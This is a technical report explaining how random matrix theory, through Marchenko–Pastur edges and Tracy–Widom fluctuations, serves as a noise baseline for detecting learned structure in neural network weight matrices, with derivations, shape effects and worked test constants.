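# Marchenko–Pastur edges and Tracy–Widom fluctuations as a noise test for trained weight matrices

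## Weight matrices, singular values and the idea of a noise baseline

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Most of them are stored in rectangular tables called weight matrices. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the network performs its task well. The Marchenko–Pastur test compares a trained weight matrix with a matrix of the same size that contains only random numbers. Random matrix theory predicts how strongly a purely random matrix can stretch an input. Researchers read stretching beyond that limit as a sign that the matrix contains structure learned in training.

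The mathematics is much older than deep learning. John Wishart described the random matrices of multivariate statistics in 1928, and Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published their law in 1967. At the end of the 1990s, physicists used it to look for information in noisy stock-market correlations. Martin and Mahoney (2018) then applied it at length to the weights of neural networks in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*.

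### What a weight matrix does to its input

A layer of a network receives a list of numbers, multiplies it by the weight matrix W, adds a list of offsets b and passes each result through a simple function f. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, write the step as

a_out = f(W a_in + b).

In their hidden layers, f is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entry of W in row i and column j sets how much input j contributes to output i. Reading the entries one by one is impractical because a single matrix in a large language model can have tens of millions of them, and a pattern that matters to the network usually involves many entries at once.

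The singular value decomposition factors any real matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns vᵢ of V are input directions, and the columns uᵢ of U are output directions. Within each of these two matrices, the columns have length one and are at right angles to each other. Σ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Multiplying an input by W scales its component along each vᵢ by sᵢ and redirects it along uᵢ, so W vᵢ = sᵢ uᵢ.

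The 2×2 matrix with first row (3, 1) and second row (−1, −3) maps the input (1, 1) to (4, −4), which is four times as long, and (1, −1) to (2, 2), which is twice as long. The two inputs are at right angles and so are their outputs, so the singular values are 4 and 2. Dividing each vector by its length gives the columns of V, which are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and the columns of U, which are (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2. Σ has 4 and 2 on its diagonal. An input in any other direction is stretched by a factor between 2 and 4. For example, (1, 0) maps to (3, −1), which is about 3.16 times as long.

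The largest singular value is thus the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input, and the corresponding column of V is the input direction stretched by that factor. Large singular values are therefore the natural place to look for learning, because a layer that has come to rely on some feature of its data should amplify that feature's direction. But a large singular value has little effect if the inputs that reach the layer rarely have a component along its direction.

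A large singular value is not enough to show that a direction was learned, however, because random matrices have large singular values too. The squared singular values of a matrix have the same sum as its squared entries (in the example, 16 + 4 = 9 + 1 + 1 + 9). Suppose a matrix has N rows and M columns, with N at least as large as M, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². The squared entries then add up to about NMσ². Since there are M singular values, their average square is about Nσ², which for a large matrix is thousands of times the variance of one entry. Whether a singular value is large therefore has to be judged against the values that noise would produce.

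### Random starting weights

Noise is a sensible baseline for a trained network because its weights usually start as random numbers. They cannot all start at zero, since identical units receive identical updates and never become different. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this with a small network of four hidden units. When all the weights started at zero, the units were still identical after 3,000 passes over the data, and the network classified 50% of the points correctly, no better than guessing. The same network reached 100% with random starting weights.

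The variance of the random initial weights also matters, and *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) derives a value for it. If a unit sums n inputs x with independent weights w of mean zero, the variance of the sum is n · Var(w) · E[x²]. When the inputs come through a ReLU, E[x²] is half the variance of the previous layer's sums, because the ReLU sets negative sums to zero. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the signal by ½ n Var(w). Setting this factor to one gives Var(w) = 2/n. The older choice of 1/n halves the variance at every layer, which shrinks it about a billionfold over thirty layers. In the paper's experiment, a 30-layer network trained when its initial weights had variance 2/n but not when they had variance 1/n.

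Common initialization schemes differ mainly in variance. The Xavier or Glorot scheme, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents it, draws weights from a Gaussian or uniform distribution with variance 2/(n_in + n_out), where n_in and n_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. Thamm and colleagues note that both distributions give the same distribution of singular values, so the choice between them does not affect the test. For current language models, *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) gives a standard deviation of 0.02 as the default in the Hugging Face library. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, also uses 0.02, except for matrices whose outputs are added to the network's main stream of activations. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes how the standard deviation for these is multiplied by 1/√(2L) for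 L blocks, which gives about 0.004 for the 12 blocks of the smallest GPT-2. The initial variance can therefore differ between matrices in the same network.

Before the first training step, the null model holds because the entries are drawn independently with mean zero and a shared variance set in the code. Details of the initialization can change that variance slightly. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on a language model with public weights, specifies a normal distribution with σ = 0.5/√d, where d is the width of the model, cut off at three standard deviations. The cutoff removes the rare larger entries and makes the actual standard deviation a little over 1% smaller than σ. Some training runs, such as fine-tuning, start from an already trained matrix instead of noise.

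### Noise plus a learned part

Training adds changes to the starting matrix. It is always possible to write the final matrix as the initial one plus the difference, and that equation is empty bookkeeping. The model behind the noise test has the same look and much more content:

W = W_noise + W_learned.

Here W_noise has independent entries of mean zero and equal variance even after training, and W_learned has low rank, so only a few of its singular values are nonzero. In random matrix theory, such a low-rank addition is called a spike. Martin and Mahoney introduce the split explicitly as an assumption. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2022) uses it to correct large singular values, which the noise inflates. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi,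 2025) bases its thresholds on it. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of the split "modeling devices" and denies that it describes trained image models as a whole.

There is a theoretical argument for this, at least at the beginning of training. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) analyses a two-layer network after one step of gradient descent, the basic training method, and proves that the first update is close to a matrix of rank one. To a first approximation, each hidden unit's update is the average of the inputs weighted by their labels, multiplied by that unit's output weight. The updates are therefore multiples of the same vector, so together they form a rank-one matrix. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, extend the analysis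 to a second step. If the two step sizes grow with the width of the network to the powers α₁ and α₂, both below ½, the low-rank part has α₂/(½ − α₁) directions, rounded down. With α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.45, there are two.

These theorems cover Gaussian inputs, a frozen output layer and one or two training steps, a much simpler setting than language model training. Even in this setting, the formula's split between noise and signal is not clean, because part of what training adds is indistinguishable from noise in the spectrum. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) writes the updated matrix as the sum of the random initialization, a spike, and a remainder of the update that behaves like extra noise and only rescales the initialization. The σ of the noise part therefore no longer equals the σ set in the initialization code.

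Over a long training run, the starting noise may disappear almost entirely. AdamW, an optimizer widely used for language models, applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) shows that the weights are then a weighted average of the initial weights and all the updates since. According to *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), the share of the initial weights falls exponentially, on a timescale τ expressed as a fraction of the whole run. At τ = 0.2, the final matrix contains the initial one multiplied by e⁻⁵, which is less than 1%.

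Experiments on small image classifiers give similar evidence. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained the same network from starting weights of many different scales. With plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate, larger starting weights led to larger final weights, and test accuracy ranged from 85.0% down to 58.6% across starting scales. With Adam, AdamW or Muon, three adaptive optimizers, the final weights moved towards a common size and accuracy varied by less than 5 percentage points. A well-tuned version of stochastic gradient descent also erased the effect, so the outcome depended on the whole training recipe. Das and colleagues varied only the scale of the starting weights, so their result does not rule out that individual weights keep some trace of their initial values. But it weakens the case for treating a trained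 matrix as its initial noise plus a few learned directions. Much of the apparent randomness in the bulk of a trained matrix's spectrum may have come from the updates, whose entries need not be independent or have equal variance.

### What the null model can reject

A null model is a hypothesis that a researcher tests against the data. Here, the hypothesis is that the matrix is pure noise, with independent entries of mean zero and equal variance. The researcher rejects it if the largest singular value is higher than such a matrix would plausibly produce. Rejection shows only that the matrix is not pure noise of that kind. The large singular value might come from a learned direction or, for example, from entries with unequal variances, and the test alone does not distinguish between them.

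Failure to reject the noise hypothesis is even weaker evidence. Thamm and colleagues, who describe random matrix theory as a "zero information hypothesis", give a counterexample in which a student network is trained until it perfectly copies a teacher network of the same design with random weights. The student has learned the teacher's function completely, but its weights still match the noise prediction because the teacher's weights are noise.

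The comparison requires the shape of the matrix, the noise variance and an allowance for chance. Trinity Large shows how much the shape matters. The entries of all its matrices start with standard deviation σ = 0.5/√3072, where 3,072 is the model's width, so σ is about 0.009. The upper edge for an N by M matrix is σ(√N + √M), ignoring the cut-off at three standard deviations. This gives 1.5 for a 3,072 by 12,288 matrix in one of the dense feed-forward layers, and 1.0 for a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix in one of the model's many smaller sub-networks, called experts. At the start of training, a singular value of 1.2 would be unremarkable in the feed-forward matrix but too large to explain as noise in the expert matrix, even though the entries of both have the same distribution.

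The role of the variance is easiest to see in finance. In *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices*, Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues took the daily price changes of 406 stocks over 1,309 days, scaled them to variance one, and computed the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix, which are squared singular values divided by the number of days. Pure noise would have kept the eigenvalues below about 2.4. The largest was 25 times that limit, too large to be noise, and corresponded to all stocks moving together. This shared movement accounted for part of the total variance, so the noise variance had to be less than one, and the best fit put it at 0.74. That lowers the edge to about 1.8, so eigenvalues between 1.8 and 2.4 no longer count as noise. About 94% of the eigenvalues fell within the fitted range. After training, the noise variance of a weight matrix is likewise no longer known and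 has to be estimated from the same spectrum that is being tested.

The Marchenko–Pastur edge is exact only for infinitely large matrices. In a finite random matrix, the largest singular value varies from draw to draw and is sometimes slightly above the edge. The Tracy–Widom distribution describes this variation. *SETOL* (2025), a theory of trained networks based on their spectra, therefore counts an eigenvalue as an outlier only if it exceeds the edge plus a Tracy–Widom allowance. Nishikawa and colleagues add a similar term to their threshold.

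### Notation and conversions

Notation varies widely between papers, although the mathematics is the same. In this report, N is the longer side of the matrix and M the shorter, however the network stores it, because transposing a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged. The aspect ratio β = M/N lies between 0 and 1. The variance of a single entry under the null model is σ², and s is a singular value of W, without rescaling.

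| Convention | Where it appears | Conversion | Upper edge in that convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect ratio Q = N/M | Martin and Mahoney; *SETOL* | β = 1/Q | σ²(1 + 1/√Q)², for eigenvalues of WᵀW/N |
| Eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N | Martin and Mahoney; Berlyand and colleagues | s = √(Nλ) | σ²(1 + √β)² |
| Singular values divided by √N, here x | Nishikawa and colleagues | s = x√N | σ(1 + √β) |
| Rescaled deviation σ̃ = σ√N | Thamm and colleagues | σ = σ̃/√N; s unchanged | σ̃(1 + √β) |

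Martin and Mahoney define their matrix as WᵀW/N but in places write WᵀW without changing the edge formula, which is correct only when the matrix is divided by N. If someone applies that formula to the eigenvalues of WᵀW for Trinity's dense matrix, the edge will be 12,288 times too low, and practically the whole spectrum will appear to be signal.

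## Theory of the bulk and its dependence on matrix shape

The matrices of Trinity Large showed how the upper edge depends on shape. The Marchenko–Pastur law also gives the lower edge of the bulk and the distribution of singular values between the two edges, both of which depend on shape.

### The law and its two edges

Let W be an N by M matrix of independent entries with mean zero and variance σ². Its squared singular values average about Nσ², so the law is simplest for the rescaled squares x = s²/(Nσ²), which average about one. If N and M grow while β = M/N stays fixed, the histogram of the M values of x approaches the density

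ρ(x) = √((x₊ − x)(x − x₋)) / (2πβx) for x₋ ≤ x ≤ x₊,

with edges x₋ = (1 − √β)² and x₊ = (1 + √β)². Outside the edges the density is zero. Undoing the rescaling gives the edges in the original units:

| Quantity | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| Squared singular values s² | σ²(√N − √M)² | σ²(√N + √M)² |
| Singular values s | σ(√N − √M) | σ(√N + √M) |

A histogram of the singular values themselves follows a different curve. In terms of y = s/(σ√N), its density is

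√((x₊ − y²)(y² − x₋)) / (πβy) for 1 − √β ≤ y ≤ 1 + √β.

This is ρ(y²) multiplied by 2y, because equal steps in y cover longer stretches of y² as y increases.

The formulas describe the M eigenvalues of WᵀW. The larger product WWᵀ has the same eigenvalues plus N − M zeros, or 3,072 zeros for a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix. These zeros follow from the shape alone, regardless of training.

### Why the spread depends on β

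If the columns of W all had the same length and were exactly at right angles, its singular values would all be equal. Columns of noise come close to this, with lengths near σ√N and a cosine between any two of typically about 1/√N, or 1/64 for N = 4,096. But each column overlaps with M − 1 others, and the squares of these cosines add up to about M/N, or β, which is also the variance of x. *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (Rice, 2026) gives the expected average of x² for Gaussian entries as 1 + β + 1/N, so the limiting value 1 + β is very accurate for a matrix with thousands of rows.

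In a 4,096 by 64 matrix of noise, β is 1/64 and the singular values lie within about 12.5% of σ√N. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (Vershynin, 2010) gives the rule of thumb that tall random matrices are approximate isometries, meaning they change the length of every input by nearly the same factor. The range of singular values widens as the matrix gets closer to square.

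A rough argument also explains the form √N ± √M. A fixed input of length one produces N independent outputs of variance σ², so the output has length about σ√N. Choosing the input to fit the noise can change this length. For a fixed output direction, the matrix gives the M input coordinates independent random weights, and an input aligned with those weights adds about σ√M, while one aligned against them subtracts about as much. Gordon's theorem, presented in Rudelson and Vershynin's *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2010), makes this precise for Gaussian entries. At every matrix size, the expected largest singular value is at most σ(√N + √M) and the expected smallest is at least σ(√N − √M).

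The gain from searching over infinitely many directions is limited because neighbouring directions give nearly the same result, so a finite grid is enough. Rudelson and Vershynin use a grid in which every direction has a neighbour within distance ½, which takes at most 5^M input directions and 5^N output directions. For one such pair and Gaussian entries, the output's component along the chosen output direction is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and it exceeds t with probability at most exp(−t²/2σ²). The number of pairs grows exponentially with N + M, while this probability falls exponentially with t², so the largest value on the grid stays below a constant multiple of σ√(N + M). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with σ = 0.02, the argument gives a limit of about 13, while the true edge is 2.56. It therefore gives the right growth with matrix size, but is too crude to locate the edge.

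### Derivation of the edges

The exact edges come from an equation for the whole spectrum at once. Rice gives a short derivation, which goes as follows in the notation of N and M. Let S = WᵀW/(Nσ²), whose eigenvalues are the values xᵢ. The Stieltjes transform of the spectrum is the average

g(z) = (1/M) Σᵢ 1/(z − xᵢ)

for a complex number z. It is useful because it contains the histogram. At a point z = x − iη just below the real line, the imaginary part of g is an average of narrow peaks, one at each eigenvalue, with width proportional to η and area π. Dividing by π and letting η shrink to zero after the matrix has grown large gives the density at x.

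1. Write G for the inverse of z − S (that is, of zI − S), so that g is the trace of G divided by M. The matrix S is a sum of N pieces, one for each row w of W. Taking the trace of (z − S)G = I and dividing by M gives zg − (1/M) Σ q = 1. The sum runs over the rows, and q = wᵀGw/(Nσ²) is the contribution of one row.

2. The contribution q is awkward because G itself depends on w. Let G′ be the same inverse computed without that row, and let a = wᵀG′w/(Nσ²). The Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse after a rank-one change, gives q = a/(1 − a).

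3. The row w is independent of G′. In wᵀG′w, the products of different entries of w therefore average out, and the squares of the entries can be replaced by σ². This leaves a ≈ tr(G′)/N. Leaving out one row among thousands barely changes the trace, so a ≈ βg.

4. All N rows contribute the same amount in the limit. Their sum divided by M is (1/β) · βg/(1 − βg), and the equation becomes

zg − g/(1 − βg) = 1.

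This equation is self-consistent in the sense that the spectrum of the whole matrix determines the contribution of each row, and the rows together determine the spectrum. Multiplying out gives the quadratic

βzg² − (z − 1 + β)g + 1 = 0,

whose solutions are

g = [z − 1 + β ± √((z − 1 + β)² − 4βz)] / (2βz).

The minus sign is correct because g must behave like 1/z for large z. *Proof Methods in Random Matrix Theory* (2022) proves that the other root cannot be the Stieltjes transform of any probability distribution on the non-negative numbers.

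The expression under the square root equals (z − x₋)(z − x₊). It is positive for real z outside the edges, so g is real there and the density is zero. Between the edges it is negative, so its square root is imaginary, and the density ρ is the imaginary part of g divided by π. For β = 1/4, the expression is z² − 2.5z + 0.5625, which is zero at the edges x₋ = 0.25 and x₊ = 2.25.

### One singular value in several shapes

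With σ = 0.02, a common starting value for language models, the square root of 4,096 contributes 0.02 × 64 = 1.28 to each edge. The other side of the matrix is then added or subtracted:

| Shape | β | Noise bulk | Position of s = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 1 | 0 to 2.56 | inside |
| 4,096 × 1,024 | 1/4 | 0.64 to 1.92 | above |
| 4,096 × 64 | 1/64 | 1.12 to 1.44 | above |
| 16,384 × 4,096 | 1/4 | 1.28 to 3.84 | inside |

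In the square matrix, a singular value of 2.2 is unremarkable, since about 6% of the singular values of pure noise, or roughly 250 of the 4,096, are larger. In the 4,096 by 1,024 matrix, the same value lies 15% above the upper edge, far more than the chance variation of the largest singular value at that size. The last row of the table has the same β as the second, so its bulk has the same form, but its singular values are twice as large because both sides of the matrix are four times as long.

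Singular values below the lower edge also count against the null model. In the 4,096 by 1,024 matrix, a singular value of 0.3 would be less than half the smallest value that noise would produce. One possible explanation would be that training had suppressed an input direction. In the square matrix, about 15% of the singular values of pure noise are below 0.3, so a value of 0.3 would not be evidence against the null model.

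The difference comes from how many dimensions the columns leave free. In the square matrix, any 4,095 columns span all but one of the 4,096 dimensions. The remaining column has length 1.28, but its component perpendicular to the others is a single random number with standard deviation 0.02. Some combination of the columns therefore almost cancels, and the matrix maps the input with those coefficients almost to zero. In the 4,096 by 1,024 matrix, any 1,023 columns leave 3,073 dimensions free, and the remaining column has a component of length about 1.11 in them, so near-cancellation is practically impossible. Rudelson and Vershynin point out that √N − √M is useless for predicting the smallest singular value of a square matrix, because it is always zero.

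Matrix shape can also bias methods that do not use the edges, such as those that rate how well a layer is trained by how slowly its spectrum declines towards large values. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) discusses the 512 by 100 final layer of an image classifier. For noise of that shape, the largest squared singular value is only about 6.7 times the smallest, so the spectrum is compact before training begins, and such methods may rate a well-trained layer as poorly trained. To correct for this, Hu and colleagues cut every matrix into overlapping blocks of one fixed aspect ratio and pool the blocks' spectra. They tested the correction on the language model LLaMA-7B by removing 80% of its weights, using the spectra to decide how many to remove from each layer. The correction lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model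 predicts text, from 96.0 to 79.4.

The Marchenko–Pastur test does not need such blocks because its formula already includes β, and cutting up the matrix would make the test less sensitive. If a learned rank-one pattern is spread evenly over a matrix, its strength is halved in a block with half the rows and half the columns. The upper edge of the noise falls only by a factor of √2, so the pattern is harder to detect.

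Convolutional layers, which image models use, have no single natural matrix shape. With 512 inputs, 512 outputs and a 3 by 3 window, the weights form nine 512 by 512 matrices, one for each position in the window. Hu and colleagues slice the layer this way. Placing the nine matrices side by side instead gives one 512 by 4,608 matrix. Noise in each slice has singular values from 0 to about 45σ, while noise in the combined matrix has singular values from about 45σ to 91σ. The weights are the same, but the two noise ranges meet only at about 45σ. An edge for a convolutional layer is therefore meaningless unless the researcher also reports how the weights were arranged.

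### The quarter circle and the median

For a square matrix, the density of the singular values simplifies to

√(4Nσ² − s²) / (πNσ²) for 0 ≤ s ≤ 2σ√N.

With suitably scaled axes, this curve is a quarter of a circle, which gives the quarter-circle law its name. The density is highest at zero and falls to zero at the upper edge. The density of the squared singular values instead grows without limit near zero, roughly as 1/(π√x). A tall spike at the left of a histogram of squared singular values is therefore normal for a square noise matrix and does not indicate that the matrix has lost rank.

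The density of the squares is skewed, so their median is below their mean. The median has no simple formula, but the tables of Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, imply these values:

| Aspect ratio | Median of s² under noise | Median singular value for N = 4,096, σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | about 0.653 Nσ² | 1.034 |
| β = 1/4 | about 0.916 Nσ² | 1.225 |

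For other shapes, (1 − β/3)Nσ² approximates the median with an error of about 2% for square matrices and less for narrower ones. The integral that Gavish and Donoho print for the median is missing a factor of 1/β in its integrand. Without this factor, the integral over the whole bulk is β instead of one, so for β below ½ it never reaches the required ½. Their tabulated values are correct.

The median is a good starting point for estimating σ, provided that the constant matches the matrix's shape, because a few large learned singular values can raise the mean square considerably but hardly move the median. If a researcher divides the median square of the 4,096 by 1,024 matrix by the constant for square matrices, the estimate of σ² is 40% too high. The upper edge then moves from 1.92 to about 2.27, so the singular value of 2.2, a clear outlier under the correct constant, falls below the edge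 and looks like noise.

### Assumptions of the theorem

The Marchenko–Pastur law assumes that the entries are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, and that both dimensions of the matrix grow in proportion. Beyond this, the distribution of the entries hardly matters, a universality that Rudelson and Vershynin compare with the central limit theorem. The law therefore covers, for example, the initial weights of the networks in Meng and Yao (2021), *Impact of classification difficulty on the weight matrices spectra in Deep Learning*, which are drawn from PyTorch's default uniform distribution.

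Yaskov (2015), in *A short proof of the Marchenko-Pastur theorem*, identifies more exactly the conditions the theorem requires. The entries within a row may have different distributions, as long as very large entries contribute a vanishing share of the variance. In his proof, the distribution matters only in the step that corresponds to step 3 above, where a trace replaces wᵀG′w. Some rows with dependent entries also allow this replacement, so a close fit to the Marchenko–Pastur curve does not prove that the entries are independent.

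The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the limit in which both sides of a matrix grow in proportion, but a researcher has one matrix of fixed size. This makes little difference to the bulk when the sides are in the thousands. It matters more for output layers, which can be very narrow. In one of Meng and Yao's networks, the last matrix connects 512 units to at most eight classes, so it has at most eight singular values, which are too few to trace a density.

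The law also does not determine the largest singular value, because it describes shares of the spectrum, and a few stray values among thousands barely change those shares. For the largest value to converge to the upper edge, the entries also need a finite fourth moment (the average of their fourth power). Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase transition for the smallest eigenvalue of high-dimensional sample correlation matrices*, attribute the proof of this convergence to Yin, Bai and Krishnaiah. They credit Bai, Silverstein and Yin with showing that the condition is necessary for almost-sure convergence, meaning with probability one along the whole sequence of growing matrices.

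The fourth power comes from comparing the number of entries with the height of the edge. A matrix's largest singular value is at least the size of its largest entry, so one huge entry is enough to push it past the edge. An N × N matrix has N² entries and an upper edge proportional to √N. If the probability of an entry larger than t falls as 1/t³, the variance is finite but the fourth moment is not. About N² × N^(−3/2) = √N entries are then at least √N in size, and they can produce outliers without any learning. The bulk still keeps its shape, because √N is a vanishing share of the N singular values. If the probability falls faster than 1/t⁴, the expected number of such entries goes to zero. Consistent with this, *A necessary and sufficient condition for edge universality* (2016) proves that a condition slightly weaker than a finite fourth moment is enough for Tracy–Widom fluctuations at the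 upper edge.

Large entries affect the lower edge less than the upper edge. Lin and colleagues cite Tikhomirov's theorem that, when the matrix is not square, finite variance is enough for the smallest singular value to converge to the lower edge. A huge entry lengthens its column, which does not help the columns cancel. Convergence can fail, however, if a researcher first rescales each of the M long columns to length one. Two columns that each have a huge entry in the same row then become nearly parallel, so their difference is close to zero. Lin and colleagues prove that the smallest singular value of the rescaled matrix tends to zero if the probability of an entry larger than t falls more slowly than 1/t³.

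None of these problems affects the usual starting weights. The fourth moment is 3σ⁴ for a Gaussian distribution and 1.8σ⁴ for a uniform one. It is also finite for a truncated Gaussian, such as the one Trinity Large uses. At initialization, the bulk and the limits of the largest and smallest singular values therefore follow from σ, N and M.

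## Theory of the largest singular value in a finite noise matrix

A singular value slightly above the upper edge may still be noise, because the edge is exact only for infinitely large matrices. Johnstone's *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* gives an example with ten observations of ten independent Gaussian variables of variance one. The squared singular values, divided by ten, have their upper edge at 4, but noise alone produces a largest value of 4.25 or more about 6% of the time. In a 4,096 by 4,096 noise matrix, a value proportionally this far above the edge would practically never occur. Judging a value just above the edge therefore requires the distribution of the largest singular value in a noise matrix of the same size.

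### The Tracy–Widom distribution

Craig Tracy and Harold Widom found the distribution in the 1990s as the limit for the largest eigenvalue of symmetric Gaussian matrices. Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, proved that the same distribution applies to the largest squared singular value of a rectangular Gaussian matrix. Subtracting a centring value and dividing by a scale, both of which depend on N and M, gives approximately the same curve for every large matrix. The probability of a value no greater than t is

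F₁(t) = exp{−½ ∫ₜ^∞ [q(x) + (x − t) q(x)²] dx},

where q solves the differential equation q″ = xq + 2q³ and approaches the Airy function Ai(x) for large x. In practice, researchers take the values from a table or a software package. The subscript 1 stands for matrices with real entries. Complex matrices follow a different curve, F₂, with a mean of −1.77, and its percentiles are wrong for weight matrices.

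F₁ has mean −1.21 and standard deviation 1.27. Its main percentiles are:

| Share of noise matrices below the value | Tracy–Widom value |
|---|---|
| 1% | −3.90 |
| 5% | −3.18 |
| 50% | −1.27 |
| 90% | 0.45 |
| 95% | 0.98 |
| 99% | 2.02 |

Zero on this scale is almost exactly the Marchenko–Pastur edge. The mean is negative and F₁(0) is about 0.83, so the largest singular value of a noise matrix usually lies slightly below the edge but exceeds it in about one matrix in six. A test that counts every singular value above the edge as learned would give false positives for those matrices.

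The Tracy–Widom distribution is skewed to the right. Its 99% point is 3.29 above the median, while its 1% point is only 2.63 below it. Far from the centre, the density falls roughly as exp(−⅔t^(3/2)) on the right and much faster, as exp(−|t|³/24), on the left. The left tail falls faster because a very low largest value requires all the singular values near the edge to crowd together lower down, while a very high one requires only one singular value to move away from the others.

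The singular values of a noise matrix are unlikely to crowd together because they are not independent. For Gaussian entries, the joint density of the squared singular values contains the product of all their pairwise differences, so it falls to zero when any two coincide, an effect physicists call repulsion. This dependence also rules out the standard statistics of extremes, which in its simplest form finds the probability that all the numbers lie below t by multiplying their separate probabilities, a step that relies on independence.

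### Why the fluctuations shrink as M^(−2/3)

The size of the fluctuations follows from how few singular values lie near the edge. In terms of the rescaled squares x = s²/(Nσ²), the Marchenko–Pastur density at a small distance δ below the upper edge x₊ is approximately

√δ / (πβ^(3/4) x₊).

The density thus thins out towards the edge as the square root of the distance. Adding it up from the edge downwards gives the share of the spectrum within δ of the edge, which is 2δ^(3/2)/(3πβ^(3/4) x₊). The largest of M values should lie roughly where this share reaches 1/M. Solving for δ gives

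δ = (3π/2)^(2/3) · √β · x₊^(2/3) · M^(−2/3).

Johnstone uses a version of this argument to explain the exponent. Repulsion keeps the spacing of the top values fairly regular, so the largest one typically fluctuates by an amount comparable to this gap. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the gap is about 113σ² for squared singular values, while the average spacing across the bulk is 4σ². If the density ended abruptly at a fixed height instead of thinning out, the gap would shrink as 1/M.

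When both sides of a matrix grow eightfold, the squared edge also grows eightfold and the fluctuation around it doubles, so the fluctuation becomes four times smaller relative to the squared edge.

Fan and Johnstone (2017), in *Tracy-Widom at Each Edge of Real Covariance and MANOVA Estimators*, prove Tracy–Widom limits at both upper and lower edges where the density falls to zero as a square root. A researcher can therefore also test for unusually small singular values, using the reflected Tracy–Widom distribution. For a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix, the lower edge of the squared singular values is 1,024σ², and the fluctuation scale there is about 8σ², compared with 35σ² at the upper edge. The lower-edge test does not work for a square matrix, because its lower edge is zero and its squared singular values are densest there.

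### Johnstone's constants and the p-value

For the upper edge, Johnstone gives a centring μ and a scale τ, both in units of σ²:

μ = (√(N − 1) + √M)²

τ = (√(N − 1) + √M) · (1/√(N − 1) + 1/√M)^(1/3)

τ is the gap from the previous argument divided by (3π/2)^(2/3), or about 2.8, and multiplied by N to undo the rescaling. The only other difference is the N − 1 in τ, which improves the approximation for small matrices.

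The test takes three steps:

1. Divide the largest squared singular value by the noise variance to get s₁²/σ².
2. Compute z = (s₁²/σ² − μ)/τ.
3. The p-value is 1 − F₁(z), the probability that pure noise produces a value at least this large.

The researcher rejects the null model at the 5% level if z exceeds 0.98, and at the 1% level if z exceeds 2.02. *RMTstat* (Johnstone, Ma and colleagues, 2022) provides functions for this in R. The function `ptw` returns F₁ by default. Its `beta` argument selects real or complex matrices and is unrelated to the aspect ratio.

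The table applies the constants to several shapes. The last column shows how far the edge moves, in units of τ, if the estimate of σ is off by 1%.

| Shape | Squared edge (σ²) | Scale τ (σ²) | 95% point (σ²) | Shift from a 1% error in σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | 2,048 | 20 | 2,066 | 2τ |
| 4,096 × 1,024 | 9,216 | 35 | 9,248 | 5τ |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,384 | 40 | 16,421 | 8τ |
| 16,384 × 4,096 | 36,864 | 55 | 36,916 | 13τ |

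For the 512 by 512 matrix, μ is 2,046 and τ is 20.2, or about 1% of the edge. The largest squared singular value averages about 2,022σ², with a standard deviation of about 26σ². For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, μ is 16,382 and τ is 40.3, or 0.25% of the edge. With σ = 0.02, the edge for this matrix's singular values is 2.56 and the 95% point is 2.563. A singular value of 2.57 gives z = 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.001, although it is only 0.4% above the edge.

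The approximation is accurate even for small matrices. In Johnstone's simulations of 10,000 matrices per shape, 94.8% of the 5 by 5 matrices and 95.0% of the 100 by 100 matrices fell below the 95% point. The approximation can be poor for long, narrow matrices whose short side is tiny, although El Karoui's *On the largest eigenvalue of Wishart matrices with identity covariance* proves that the same constants remain valid in the limit when one side grows much faster than the other. Ma's *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limit for the largest eigenvalue* (2008) replaces N − 1 and M with N − ½ and M − ½, which reduces the error from order M^(−1/3) to order M^(−2/3).

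In Ma's simulations of 5,000 by 5 matrices, the test statistic fell below the 95% point in 97.1% of cases with the original constants and 95.7% with the new ones. The original constants therefore gave a false-alarm rate of 2.9% instead of 5%. Ma's constants are the better choice for an output layer with few classes. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the two versions of the test are practically identical. Ma's proof requires M to be even and different from N, but his simulations show the same accuracy for square matrices.

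### An error in σ outweighs the correction

The test divides by σ², so its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of σ. At 4,096 by 4,096, a 1% error in σ moves the squared edge by 2%, or about 330σ², which is about eight times the fluctuation scale. The Tracy–Widom correction at the 5% level, from the edge to the 95% point, is only about 37σ², so an error of little more than 0.1% in σ can cancel it.

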